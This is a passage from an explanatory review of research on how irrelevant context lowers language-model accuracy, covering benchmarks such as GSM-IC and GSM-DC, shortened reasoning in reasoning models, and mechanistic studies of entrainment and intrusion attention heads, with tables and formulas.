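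Accuracy with chain-of-thought prompting was 72.4% on a sample of 4,000 altered problems, compared with 95.0% on the originals. Part of this drop may have occurred because Shi and colleagues kept only problems that at least one of their prompting methods had solved, so almost any change in wording was likely to lower accuracy by a few points. That doesn't explain why some added sentences lowered accuracy much more than others. Accuracy was 80.7% with off-topic sentences, such as one about somebody's shoe size, and 63.1% with sentences on the problem's own topic. Sentences about a relative or neighbor of someone in the problem also lowered accuracy more than sentences about strangers, while the size of the added number mattered less.

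A stricter score counts a problem as solved only if the model gets every altered version right. By that standard the model solved 6 of the 100.

Two simple changes to the prompt helped a little. Telling the model to "feel free to ignore irrelevant information" raised accuracy from 72.4% to 77.8%, and putting an irrelevant sentence in the worked example, with a solution that ignored it, raised accuracy to 76.8%. Neither change made the model noticeably worse at ordinary problems. Self-consistency, which samples 20 solutions and takes the most common answer, did much better, at 88.1%. At least one of the 20 solutions was correct for 99.7% of the altered problems, so the irrelevant sentence made correct solutions less likely but rarely prevented them entirely. Even with self-consistency, the model solved every version of only 30 of the 100 problems.

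### Distractors in controlled numbers

GSM-IC adds one irrelevant sentence to a short problem and grades only the final answer, so it can't measure how the damage grows with more distractors or identify the step where a solution went wrong. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces GSM-DC, a benchmark designed to do both.

Each GSM-DC problem starts as a graph. The nodes are quantities, and an arrow from one to another means the second depends on the first. A program picks the chain of quantities needed for the answer, then adds other quantities, called distractors, outside it. Arrows can run from the chain to a distractor but never back, so no distractor can affect the answer. Templates turn the graph into sentences, which the program then shuffles.

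In one problem, an arts campus has 3 T&T Supermarkets. A science park has one more Zion Market than that, and the arts campus has four times as many Meat Markets as the science park has Zion Markets. The task is to find the number of Meat Markets. The science park has 4 Zion Markets, so the arts campus has 16 Meat Markets, which the benchmark records as 1 because it uses arithmetic modulo 5 to keep numbers small. One distractor gives the number of supermarkets on an engineering campus. Another defines the number of Seafood Supermarkets as the sum of the three quantities above, which a model can calculate but doesn't need.

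Because the program has the correct chain, it can grade the working automatically. Path accuracy is the share of solutions that use every necessary quantity and no others. Step accuracy also requires every calculation to be right. The difference is the share of solutions that use the right quantities but contain a calculation error.

Six models attempted problems of two to five steps with 1 to 15 distractors. On five-step problems, Grok-3-Beta's step accuracy fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with fifteen, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26% to 2%. Final-answer accuracy fell less. A solution that computes an unneeded quantity fails on step accuracy even if its final answer is right, so these percentages understate how often a user would get a correct result.

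Yang and colleagues also report that distractors do more damage on longer problems. They describe the error rate $E$ with a power law,

$$E(m) \propto m^{\delta}$$

where $m$ is the number of distractors, and give Grok-3-Beta an exponent $\delta$ of about 0.11 on two-step problems and 0.49 on five-step problems. The second exponent is hard to reconcile with the results. It would multiply the error rate by about 3.8 between one distractor and fifteen, but the fall in step accuracy from 43% to 19% means that errors rose from 57% to 81%, a factor of 1.4. The direction of the trend is more believable than the exponents.

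The most useful result comes from Yang and colleagues, who trained copies of LLaMA-3.2-1B, a very small model, on 30,000 problems with different amounts of distraction. The table gives step accuracy on new problems of up to 15 steps, the range covered in training.

| Distractors in training | Tested with distractors | Tested without |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.91% | 81.95% |
| Few | 64.79% | 67.33% |
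| Medium | 65.79% | 69.39% |
| Many | 77.95% | 82.30% |
| Mixed | 73.23% | 78.09% |

Training with many distractors more than doubled accuracy on problems that contained distractors, without lowering accuracy on clean problems. Training with only a few distractors made the model considerably worse on clean problems, and the study does not explain why.

After training on clean problems, the model took a wrong path on 58.7% of the distracting ones, and on another 5.4% it followed the right path but miscalculated. Mixed training reduced those shares to 25.3% and 1.5%. In both cases, far more errors came from choosing the wrong quantities than from miscalculating, though the distractors may have disturbed the arithmetic too.

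On problems of 16 to 22 steps, longer than any in training, the best version scored only 18.57%. Adding a search over possible next steps, with a second model scoring each partial solution, raised this to 24.17%. No larger model received the same training, and the newest models in the prompting tests date from 2025.

### Length without content

The distractors in both benchmarks are short, and long documents seem to have a different effect. The Decoder's *Irrelevant input causes LLM failures* describes an MIT experiment on 13 models, in which researchers filled up to 90% of the context window with material such as Wikipedia entries and financial reports before asking GSM8K questions. The models solved 55.89% fewer problems on average. Unnecessary details on the problem's own topic reduced the number solved by only 7.01%, although on-topic sentences were the more harmful kind in GSM-IC. This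 is probably because the documents were so much longer. One model, o1-preview, was barely affected. It was an early reasoning model, trained to write out long working before it answers.

Du and colleagues separated the effect of input length from the effect of content by putting filler between the facts and the question. The filler was essays by the programmer Paul Graham, blank space, or text masked from the model's attention. With masked filler, the model effectively processed the same words as in the short version, but the question was tens of thousands of positions further from the facts.

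The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with about 30,000 tokens of filler. One task is to add up three variables from a list of 50. The others are GSM8K, the multiple-choice questions of MMLU and the programming problems of HumanEval.

| Task | Llama-3.1-8B: essays | Blank | Masked | Mistral-7B: essays | Blank | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding variables | −85.0 | −48.0 | −50.0 | −66.0 | −28.0 | −34.0 |
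| GSM8K | −12.3 | −7.0 | −19.6 | −34.2 | −30.0 | −15.1 |
| MMLU | −24.2 | −20.2 | −21.1 | −20.3 | −14.0 | −11.8 |
| HumanEval | −47.6 | −31.7 | −50.0 | −34.8 | −11.0 | −7.9 |

On MMLU, Llama's score fell almost as much with masked filler as with essays, so distraction by the words explains little of that drop. On the addition task, its score fell 35 points more with essays than with masked filler. Smaller differences between columns are less reliable because Du and colleagues ran each experiment once.

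When the researchers put the blank space before everything else, so that the question directly followed the facts, Llama still lost between 7 and 20 points on the four tasks. Distance from the facts therefore doesn't fully explain the drop either. The researchers relate the problem to earlier work suggesting that training leaves models with a positional bias.

One possible remedy is to have the model copy out the relevant text, then solve the problem in a fresh prompt that contains only the copy. In a test of Mistral on GSM8K, with 26,250 tokens of essays in the context, this raised accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. The method depends on the model picking out the right text, which is harder in real documents than in this test, where the relevant facts were all in one labeled block.

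Losses this large are known only for older and mostly small models. GPT-4o lost 7 points on GSM8K with 30,000 tokens of blank space in its context. Zhang and colleagues' 10,000 tokens of made-up words barely changed GPT-5.5's average accuracy.

### Yes-or-no questions about images

Irrelevant text can also push a model toward one particular answer. *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four open models that accept images. Each model answered yes-or-no questions about a picture, such as whether it contained a certain object. The researchers then added an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia, either by appending it to the question or by introducing it as a caption "possibly related to the image". They recorded the yes rate, the share of answers that were yes, and the flip rate, the share of questions whose answer changed.

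The strongest effect was in Qwen2-VL-7B on the MME benchmark, where yes is the right answer to exactly half the questions. The bare sentence flipped 4.3% of the model's answers and lowered its yes rate by 2.8 points. The same kind of sentence introduced as a possible caption flipped 42.0% and lowered the yes rate by 41.7 points. Almost all of the flips with the caption wording were therefore from yes to no, and accuracy fell from 87.6% to 60.1%. Most of the other combinations of model and benchmark also shifted toward no, by smaller amounts. Exceptions included LLaVA-1.5-7B on the GQA benchmark, whose yes rate rose by 9.1 points with the caption wording.

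This is weaker evidence about irrelevant text because the caption wording encourages the model to connect the sentence with the image. In a control experiment on LLaVA-1.5-7B, the introductory line alone flipped 13.5% of answers, compared with 16.5% when a sentence followed it. When the text came before the question, the flip rate was only 3.7%. The size of the effect also varies within the study. The main results list a flip rate of 2.3% for the same model, benchmark and nominal condition that produced 16.5% in the control experiment.

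Wang and colleagues found a simple pattern behind the flips. Like Sainath, they measured the log-odds of an answer, here of yes. If $m_0$ is the log-odds without the text and $m_c$ the log-odds with it, then approximately

$$m_c = a\,m_0 + b$$

For LLaVA-1.5-7B on a test of object recognition, $a$ was about 0.55 and $b$ about −1.05. The irrelevant text roughly halved the log-odds of yes and then lowered them by about 1. An answer stayed yes only if its original log-odds were above 1.05/0.55, or about 1.9, which corresponds to a probability of 87%. A model that was 80% sure of yes would therefore switch to no.

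This resembles the shifted bias that Sainath found in logic questions, and part of it can also be reversed. Applying the formula backward to new questions raised accuracy from 78.0% to 84.6%, close to the original 86.1%. The models in this study are small and mostly date from 2023 and 2024, so there is no figure here for the image models people use in 2026.

### Shorter reasoning

Recent evidence on irrelevant text in hard problems comes from reasoning models. *Reasoning Shift*, by Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, measures how many tokens such a model writes before it answers, as well as whether the answer is right. The researchers gave each of five models the same problems in four conditions:

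- Alone: one message containing the problem.
- Paired: one message containing two independent problems, both of which the model must solve. The token count is the total divided by two.
- Long input: 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, labeled as old data, followed by the problem.
- Second turn: a conversation in which the model has already solved a different problem.

The problems were 400 olympiad questions from IMOAnswerBench and the graduate-level science questions from GPQA. Each cell gives accuracy, followed in parentheses by the average number of reasoning tokens when the model was given only the problem, or by the percentage change from that average in the other conditions.

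| Model | Alone | Paired | Long input | Second turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Olympiad problems** | | | | |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% (28,771) | 62.4% (−30%) | 67.8% (−43%) | 67.0% (−40%) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% (9,240) | 52.8% (−39%) | 67.0% (−32%) | 71.0% (−19%) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% (24,180) | 64.0% (−28%) | 64.0% (−51%) | 69.3% (−18%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.8% (23,090) | 67.0% (−41%) | 80.3% (−14%) | 82.5% (−6%) |
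| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% (29,615) | 65.0% (−34%) | 70.8% (−21%) | 72.8% (+3%) |
| **GPQA** | | | | |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.1% (12,364) | 83.6% (−41%) | 82.1% (−44%) | 83.8% (−62%) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 84.1% (3,638) | 79.8% (−39%) | 82.6% (−44%) | 78.5% (−63%) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 78.3% (10,762) | 64.0% (−31%) | 57.6% (−66%) | 72.5% (−58%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.6% (12,927) | 89.4% (−39%) | 89.6% (−16%) | 88.7% (−74%) |
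| Kimi K2 Thinking | 81.6% (11,121) | 70.7% (−31%) | 78.0% (−31%) | 73.2% (−58%) |

Reasoning was shorter than with the problem alone in 29 of the 30 comparisons. The exception was Kimi K2 Thinking, whose reasoning became slightly longer on the second turn of an olympiad conversation. With Shakespeare in the context, Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning on olympiad problems fell from 28,771 tokens to 16,415, and its accuracy dropped by 6.7 points. On GPQA, gpt-oss-120b's reasoning fell from 10,762 tokens to 3,711, and its accuracy dropped by 20.7 points.

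The largest cut in tokens was 74%, when Gemini 3 Flash went from 12,927 tokens to 3,334 on the second turn of a GPQA conversation, but its accuracy only fell from 89.6% to 88.7%. Many of the tokens it normally uses on these questions seem to be unnecessary, so the number of missing tokens is a poor guide to the number of extra errors. Some of the accuracy changes are also small enough to be chance, because a score near 75% on 400 problems has a standard error of about 2 points.

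The paired condition caused most of the largest losses on olympiad problems, but it is weak evidence of spillover. The user asked the model to solve both problems, so neither was irrelevant.

In further tests, the researchers ran 30 olympiad problems 50 times each on Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b. The Shakespeare text hurt performance mostly on problems the models already found medium or hard. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a few hundred irrelevant tokens were enough to shorten Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18%, and much longer inputs shortened it by about half. With reasoning switched off, the same model's written solutions shrank by only 19% after a long input.

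Because Shakespeare's plays would not normally precede a math problem, the researchers also tested olympiad lemmas with their proofs. The results were similar, with gpt-oss-120b writing 11,055 tokens and scoring 63.5% after the lemmas, compared with 11,876 tokens and 64.0% after the plays. The effect also appeared in programming, where Qwen3.5-27B wrote 6,222 tokens per problem on the second turn of a conversation, down from 22,837, and its accuracy fell from 87% to 81%.

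Unlike the earlier results on length, these results hold for models released in late 2025 and 2026. However, the five models are mid-sized or open, and they don't include the most capable commercial models.

### What the models leave out

The models did not seem confused by the plays. In its reasoning, Qwen3-32B, an older model that the researchers used for closer analysis, only remarked briefly that the text about Coriolanus had nothing to do with the problem, then went on with the mathematics.

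Most of the shortening came after the model had found an answer. On MATH-500, Qwen3-32B first stated a candidate answer after an average of 797 tokens when given the problem alone and 698 with the long input, a 12% reduction. The rest of its reasoning shrank by 36%, from an average of 2,624 tokens to 1,677. In that part, a model usually double-checks its work or tries another method.

This comparison doesn't show whether the filler caused the model to stop early, because reasoning written after a long input might simply be easier to finish. To find out, the researchers took reasoning traces that Qwen3-32B had produced with irrelevant context and deleted the last 64 tokens of each. They then put different amounts of filler before the same problem and partial reasoning, and had the model write 64 new tokens.

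| Filler in the context | Traces that finish | Traces with "Wait" | Traces with "But" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 11% | 46% |
| 128 tokens | 26% | 10% | 38% |
| 16,000 tokens | 46% | 5% | 20% |

The reasoning so far is identical in every row, so the filler must cause the difference. For example, after confirming that 196 has nine divisors, the model proposed one more check when there was no filler, but with 16,000 tokens of filler it wrote its final answer.

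The effect was less uniform in the other two models. Among traces that Qwen3.5-27B had written after a long input, 3.1% finished when the filler was absent and 11.0% when it was present. For Gemma 4 31B, 16.1% finished with or without the filler, but an earlier conversation in the context raised the rate to 32.9%. The kind of context that shortens checking evidently differs between models.

In a related test of confidence, the researchers again cut traces off near the end, then asked the model to rate how likely its partial solution was to be correct. Qwen3-32B rated the same traces, all written with the problem alone, with and without filler in the context. It gave the top rating 62.0% of the time without filler and 90.4% with 16,000 tokens of filler. On a scale from 0 to 99, the difference was much smaller, with the top score given 85.9% of the time without filler and 90.4% with it. The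 model may check less because the filler makes it more confident, but the experiment does not establish that, and the reduced checking and higher confidence could have a common cause.

### Attempts to restore the checking

To test whether missing checks explained the lower accuracy, the researchers took olympiad solutions that models had written with Shakespeare's plays in their context, added the sentence "Wait, let's check everything again", and let the models continue. Gemma 4 31B's accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3% with the plays still in context, and to 71.8% when the researchers removed them before it continued, close to the 72.7% it scored on the problems alone. So the filler made checking less effective as well as less frequent. Qwen3.5-27B recovered less, reaching 69.3% even with the plays removed, short of its original 74.5%.

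Asking for more effort in the prompt did not prevent the shortening. When a long instruction demanded the absolute maximum of reasoning, gpt-oss-120b wrote about 14% more tokens both with and without Shakespeare's plays, so the plays still cut its token count by 51%. Its accuracy after the plays was 61.8%, slightly lower than with the ordinary prompt. The instruction did improve the other two models' accuracy, from 67.0% to 70.9% for Gemma and from 67.8% to 70.5% for Qwen3.5-27B, even though Qwen wrote slightly fewer tokens.

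Fine-tuning restored the length of the model's reasoning but not all of its accuracy. The researchers trained Olmo-3-7B-Think-SFT on reasoning examples, most of which began with irrelevant text or conversation. After 32,000 tokens of Shakespeare, the original model wrote 1,908 tokens per MATH-500 problem, while the fine-tuned model wrote 2,806, close to the 2,869 it wrote with no filler. Fine-tuning raised accuracy from 91.4% to 93.8% with the Shakespeare and from 94.5% to 96.1% without it, so the accuracy lost to the filler fell only from 3.1 points to 2.3. With 32,000 tokens of unrelated conversation, the loss grew from 5.4 points to 6.3. Since the fine-tuned model wrote nearly as much after Shakespeare as without it but still solved fewer problems, shorter reasoning cannot be the only way irrelevant text does harm.

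### Whether more reasoning protects a model

Zhang and colleagues found that raising the reasoning effort made a model's answers less sensitive to irrelevant text, while *Reasoning Shift* shows that irrelevant text makes models reason less. The two findings are compatible because an effort setting does not fix how many tokens a model writes. In the Shakespeare test, gpt-oss-120b wrote half as much as it did without the irrelevant text, even at its "xhigh" effort setting. Turning up the effort therefore gives a developer some protection, but less than tests on clean prompts would suggest, because irrelevant text also shortens the reasoning.

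The protection also has a limit, since more checking adds little once a model has checked an easy answer. The worst losses that Zhang and colleagues measured stopped shrinking at medium effort. Similarly, Gemini 3 Flash did three-quarters less reasoning on science questions with almost no loss of accuracy.

Extra reasoning can hurt accuracy when the irrelevant material resembles the question. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) compared random documents, unrelated chats and distractors that a language model had written for each question. On BBEH-Mini, a set of difficult reasoning problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 70.2% with no distractor, 66.3% with a random document, 58.5% with an unrelated chat and 35.2% with a distractor written for the question. In these noisy settings, accuracy declined as the reasoning grew longer, and the researchers conclude that the models were increasingly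 misreading the distractors. Rodionov and colleagues chose Shakespeare's plays partly to avoid this problem, so that no model would spend effort trying to fit the text into its solution.

*Reasoning Shift* therefore describes what happens when a model can easily dismiss the irrelevant text, while *Lost in the Noise* shows what can happen when it can't. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) similarly found that the effect of longer reasoning depends on the task. Models that reasoned longer stayed highly accurate on standard arithmetic but became less accurate on some problems designed to expose this weakness.

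How a model reasons therefore matters as well as how much it writes. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with the usual reward for correct answers and another for picking out the helpful information in a noisy context. With tailored distractors, its average score over 11 benchmarks was 24.6 before training, 31.5 after training with only the reward for correct answers, and 33.4 with both rewards. Most of the gain came simply from training on noisy problems, as it had for the small model trained on GSM-DC.

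## How irrelevant text interferes inside the model

Comparing answers with and without irrelevant text shows that the text affects them, but not how it does so inside the model. Finding out how requires measuring and altering the values the model computes internally, which researchers can only do with open weights. Most of this work therefore uses models with about 7 to 13 billion parameters (the numbers learned in training), and most of it tests them on completing short factual sentences. A typical prompt is "Computers are useful. The capital of Germany is", where the sentence about computers lowers the logit of "Berlin".

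### How a model builds up an answer

A language model processes its context in a series of layers. At each token's position it keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, and every layer adds to this list. The attention heads add information from that position and earlier ones. Then a component called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) adds information based on what is already at the position. At "Germany", for instance, the MLPs add information about things associated with Germany. In symbols, a layer turns the residual stream $x$ at one position into

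$$x' = x + \sum_h o_h + m$$

where $o_h$ is the output of head $h$ and $m$ is the output of the MLP.

After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into logits. Each token $t$ in the vocabulary has a direction $u_t$, and the token's logit measures how strongly the residual stream points that way. Because the stream is a sum, researchers can split a logit into parts, and head $h$ contributes roughly $o_h \cdot u_t$. This method, called direct logit attribution, shows how much a head adds directly to the logit for "Berlin", but it leaves out the head's effects through later layers. Researchers therefore also switch heads off or replace their outputs and check what the model then predicts.

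### Words in the context become more likely

A language model gives higher logits to words that have appeared in its context, even if they have nothing to do with the question. Niu and colleagues named this effect contextual entrainment. In one test, they put a single random word, such as "Promotion", before "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are" and measured the random word's logit. The logits of such words rose in all five models. These words normally have a probability between 0.00001 and 0.001, and appearing in the context can multiply it by 10 to 100.

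Entrainment rarely produces a wrong answer by itself, because even a hundredfold increase only raises a word's probability from 0.01% to 1%. When Niu and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B for capital cities after a statement about another capital, the distracting city rose from an average rank of 1,757 among possible next tokens to 38, but the correct capital stayed first. The effect matters more when the repeated word is a plausible answer. For example, the single word "Asia" was enough to distract the model when it was asked which continent Greece is on.

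Models also copy in a better-known way, called induction. If "Harry Potter" appears early in a text and "Harry" appears again later, the model predicts "Potter". Entrainment doesn't need a cue like the repeated "Harry". It does depend partly on meaning, because false statements cause more of it than true ones. Before a question about Greece, "Japan is in Africa" raised the logit of "Africa" more than "Japan is in Asia" raised that of "Asia".

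### Switching off the heads that copy

To find the heads responsible, Niu and colleagues gave each of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 attention heads an on-off switch and trained the switches by gradient descent. The training favored settings that raised the correct answer's logit relative to the distracting word's while switching off as few heads as possible. This finds heads that work together, which testing one head at a time could miss.

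For questions about capitals, the method selected 36 heads. Switching them off lowered the distracting city's average rank on new questions from 38 to 1,290, close to its rank without the distracting statement. The model lost only 0.2 to 3 points on arithmetic, spelling correction and translation. But each type of fact had its own set of heads, ranging from 30 for national languages to 110 for product manufacturers, so switching off the heads for capitals would not remove entrainment in general.

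Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, looked for attention heads shared across different types of fact. They measured how much including a sentence in the context raises that sentence's average log-probability per token as a continuation. In six models, putting a sentence such as "Paris is part of France" before a question such as "Which country is Tokyo in?" raised this measure by 2.02 on average. Switching off the heads selected for each type of fact reduced the increase to 0.05. Switching off only the heads selected for at least half of the 16 types, which make up 2–4% of all heads, reduced it to 1.11.

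Copying accounts for about half of the accuracy loss in their results. The six models answered 77.5% of the questions correctly without context and 60.7% with the distracting sentence, a loss of 16.8 points. Switching off the heads for each type of fact removed nearly all the entrainment, but the sentence still lowered accuracy by 8.6 points, from 70.7% to 62.1%. These averages depend heavily on the base version of Gemma-2-9B, which fell from 61.5% to 7.8% when the sentence was present, but the loss also roughly halved across the other five models.

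### How copying changes with model size

Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, measured entrainment in two families of models, each trained in several sizes. They fitted a power law,

$$E(N) = a\,N^{b}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $E$ is the rise in the distracting word's logit. A positive exponent $b$ means that larger models copy more.

| Context | Cerebras-GPT: 111M | 13B | Exponent $b$ | Pythia: 410M | 12B | Exponent $b$ |
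|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 9.69 | 2.30 | −0.33 | 4.85 | 2.06 | −0.26 |
| Related | 7.06 | 3.90 | −0.14 | 4.78 | 3.69 | −0.09 |
| Irrelevant | 3.02 | 4.61 | +0.09 | 2.09 | 2.72 | +0.08 |
| Random | 0.82 | 1.97 | +0.22 | 1.68 | 2.78 | +0.16 |

In the Cerebras-GPT family, making a model ten times larger multiplies the effect of a random word by about 1.65 and cuts the effect of a false statement by about half. The researchers suggest that larger models are better both at copying patterns from the context and at filtering out content that conflicts with what they learned in training. This filtering would apply to a false statement about Germany's capital but not to a random word like "Calculator", which contradicts nothing the model learned. The researchers measured only the models' outputs, so they have not shown that two separate mechanisms exist.

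This does not mean that larger models answer with random words more often. As the Cerebras-GPT models grew, the correct answer's lead over the random word increased from 5.5 to 8.2 logits, because larger models know the facts better. The fitted curve is also an unreliable basis for predictions about today's much larger models, because the effect of irrelevant sentences stopped increasing at 2.7 billion parameters, where it had reached 4.67.

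Liu and Chu found a different pattern in newer models. In the Qwen3 family, larger models tended to repeat the context less, but it had more influence on what else they were likely to write. Between 0.6 billion and 32 billion parameters, the tendency to repeat a whole opinion statement fell from 3.91 to 3.35, while the statement's effect on the probability of a different opinion that answered the question rose from 0.06 to 0.27.

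### A wrong answer of the right type

Irrelevant text can lead a model to a specific wrong answer that does not appear in the text. In *Stochastic Chameleons*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3-8B the unfinished sentence "The original language of A Secret was", and the model continued with "French". When they put "Honda Civic, produced by Honda" before the sentence, it continued with "Japanese". The sentence calls for a language and Honda is associated with Japan, and the model combined the two. Similarly, a statement that Amilcare Ponchielli plays opera led the model to name Italian as the original language of *A Hunting Accident*.

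The researchers paired each of 27,600 such questions with 3,900 irrelevant statements. Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell only from 47.2% to 43.1%, but 38.3% of its answers changed, many from one wrong answer to another. To see whether the changes followed the Honda pattern, the researchers examined 500 answers that ranked in the model's top three with the context but outside its top ten without it. Of these, 71.0% were of the right type and reflected something identifiable in the context. This figure doesn't apply to all the model's mistakes, because the researchers had selected answers that the context introduced.

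Cheng and colleagues also saw this pattern inside the model. They converted the residual stream into logits after every layer to follow an answer as it formed. In early and middle layers, the top-scoring token often named the type of answer, such as "languages". Specific answers then became more likely, including "French", based on the question, and "Japanese", based on the context. These two competed between layers 17 and 24 of the model's 32, and "Japanese" overtook "French" in cases where it became the final answer.

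To test whether those layers mattered, the researchers took 1,000 cases in which the context had determined the answer and blocked attention to the context in layers 17 and 24. In 465 of them, the model switched to an answer based on the question. The average probability of the context's answer fell by 12.4 points, compared with 4.5 points when the researchers blocked two random layers instead. Llama-3-70B was affected almost as often as the 8B model, with the context determining the top answer in about 24% of all cases compared with 25%. However, these are base models completing sentence fragments, and some of their answers were poor even without the context. For example, Llama-3-8B answered "Alpha" when asked which continent Alpha Island belongs to.

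### Why "Berlin" loses support

The Honda statement suggests a plausible wrong answer, but "Computers are useful" does not suggest any city. It could still make "Berlin" less probable by raising the logit of "Computers", but that would not lower the logit of "Berlin" itself. In the example from *The Intrusion Pathway*, the logit of "Berlin" does fall, by 1.1, and a longer sentence about computers lowers it by 2.3. Kukreja and colleagues traced what happens in five base models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-2 XL.

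A token's probability depends on the differences between its logit and the others, so its logit can fall without its probability falling. After short irrelevant sentences, the correct answer's logit in Llama-3.1-8B fell by 1.45 on average, but its lead over the strongest competitor shrank by only 0.28. After paragraphs of about 100 tokens, the logit fell by 1.88 and the lead by 1.20. In Qwen2.5-7B, short irrelevant sentences raised the correct answer's logit by 0.52.

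The MLPs first add associated information to the words they process. The irrelevant sentence leaves what they add to "Germany" effectively unchanged, but they also add information to "Computers". The model therefore has information about computers as well as Germany.

Some attention heads then copy content from the irrelevant sentence to the last position, the word "is", where the model predicts the next token. To check this, Kukreja and colleagues replaced the information at one word's position with that of another word, without changing how much attention the position received. The heads' output shifted toward the new word. The heads still copied, though more weakly, after the researchers removed the repeated cues that induction needs.

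Other heads, in the middle layers, pick out answers from useful context. They put 19–27% of their attention on a correct answer in a matching statement, but only about 1% on unrelated filler, such as the mention of computers. So the model retains its information about Germany, and the heads that look up answers mostly ignore the filler, yet the filler still weakens the model's preference for "Berlin".

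To find the heads involved in this loss, Kukreja and colleagues gave each head an intrusion score:

$$s(h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_h^{(i)}\,\max\!\left(0,\; D_h^{(i,\text{clean})} - D_h^{(i,\text{irr})}\right)$$

$a_h^{(i)}$ is the share of the head's attention from the last position that goes to the irrelevant text in example $i$. The two $D$ terms are the head's direct contributions to the correct answer's logit without and with that text. If a head puts 20% of its attention on the irrelevant sentence and its contribution to "Berlin" falls from 0.5 to 0.2, that example adds 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 to the head's score before averaging. The example adds nothing if the head puts no attention on the sentence or its contribution to "Berlin" stays the same. The researchers call the highest-scoring heads intrusion heads.

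They then split each head's output into a part from the irrelevant text, $P_h$, and a part from everything else (mostly the question), $U_h$. The table shows how a short irrelevant sentence changed the combined direct contribution of 20 intrusion heads to the correct answer, and where the change came from. It omits a small contribution from the start-of-text marker.

| Model | Total change | Irrelevant text | Subject ("Germany") | Relation ("capital of") | Last position ("is") |
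|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.06 | 0.00 | +0.04 | −0.03 | −0.07 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.07 | −0.01 | +0.02 | +0.05 | −0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.25 | +0.07 | −0.06 | +0.05 | −0.33 |
| Pythia-6.9B | −0.66 | 0.00 | −0.28 | −0.23 | −0.15 |
| GPT-2 XL | −2.95 | −0.04 | −1.08 | −1.41 | −0.37 |

The irrelevant text mostly raises the scores of its own words, such as "Computers", and barely lowers the score of the correct answer, "Berlin", directly. The score of "Berlin" falls mainly because the same attention heads now contribute less from the question. The drop is large in GPT-2 XL and Pythia, the two oldest models, and very small in Llama and Mistral.

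The contribution is weaker partly because attention to the irrelevant sentence has to come from elsewhere in the context. In GPT-2 XL, the intrusion heads moved 25% of their attention to the sentence, a good part of it from the question. This explains little in Llama-3.1-8B, where the sentence took 9%, nearly all of it from the marker that opens the text. In that model, the information at the last position may itself have changed, since earlier heads have already mixed other material into it.

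The sentence's content may also matter less than its presence. Compared with neutral filler of the same length, the irrelevant sentence still promoted its own words, but much of the difference in support for the correct answer disappeared. This fits Du and colleagues' finding that even blank filler lowers accuracy.

### Why copying is not the whole explanation

In Llama-3.1-8B, the intrusion heads are clearly not the same group as the entrainment heads that Niu and colleagues found. The two groups should match if copying caused all the damage, but none of the 20 highest-scoring intrusion heads is among the 36 entrainment heads for capitals. Chance alone would produce an overlap of only 0.7 heads, so the lack of overlap doesn't show that heads in one group are less likely to be in the other.

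Stronger evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who placed made-up words before test questions and found that many questions became easier. The made-up words share almost nothing with the questions or answers, so copying them should not favor one answer over another. Copying could make every real answer slightly less likely, but it could not explain the improvements. Zhang and colleagues conclude that copying based on overlapping words cannot account for the effect alone. No study has yet traced what the made-up words change inside a model. They may weaken the question's contribution, because any extra text can draw attention away from it, but that explanation would also have to account for the improvements.

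### Masking the intrusion heads

If a few heads cause much of the interference, blocking their access to irrelevant text might restore the lost accuracy. Switching them off entirely would also remove their support for "Berlin". Kukreja and colleagues instead masked the attention from the last position to the context, so that the heads could still use the question. Softmax then redistributes the blocked attention over the remaining positions. If the head's inputs stay the same, masking changes its output as follows:

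$$P_h + U_h \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{U_h}{1-a_h}$$

Masking the irrelevant text removes its contribution to an attention head's output and strengthens the contribution from the rest of the context. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so if 30% of its attention was on the irrelevant text, masking multiplies the remaining contribution by 1/0.7, or about 1.43. If the rest of the context had been adding 0.35 to the logit of "Berlin", it would now add 0.50.

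The researchers used only simple factual questions to choose about ten attention heads in each of four models, roughly 1% of each model's total. They left out heads that ranked high for finding answers in useful context. They then masked the chosen heads on GSM-DC, GSM-IC, HotpotQA (questions that require two Wikipedia passages) and PubMedQA (questions about biomedical abstracts), each with irrelevant material added. Recovery is the share of lost accuracy that an intervention restores. On GSM-IC, Mistral-7B scored 66% without irrelevant material, 38% with it, and 51% with it when the heads were masked. Masking therefore restored 13 of the 28 lost points, a recovery of 46%.

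| Test | Ten heads masked | Twenty heads masked | Final state replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-DC | 57.3% | 28.8% | 96.7% |
| GSM-IC | 58.5% | 27.8% | 108.8% |
| HotpotQA | 48.5% | 29.5% | 85.5% |
| PubMedQA | 63.3% | 35.9% | 99.3% |
| Average | 56.9% | 30.5% | 97.6% |

Masking twenty heads did worse than masking ten because the larger set included heads that the models also need for useful context. When the researchers searched for intrusion heads separately on each test, they found at least nine of the same ten heads every time, which suggests that different tasks share them. The 57% average may be somewhat too high. In the comparison of all three interventions on the same PubMedQA conditions, masking ten heads recovered 45.3%, which would lower the overall average to about 52%. Masking can also hurt performance. Adding one irrelevant abstract raised Pythia's PubMedQA score from 62% to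 66%, and the mask reduced it to 57%.

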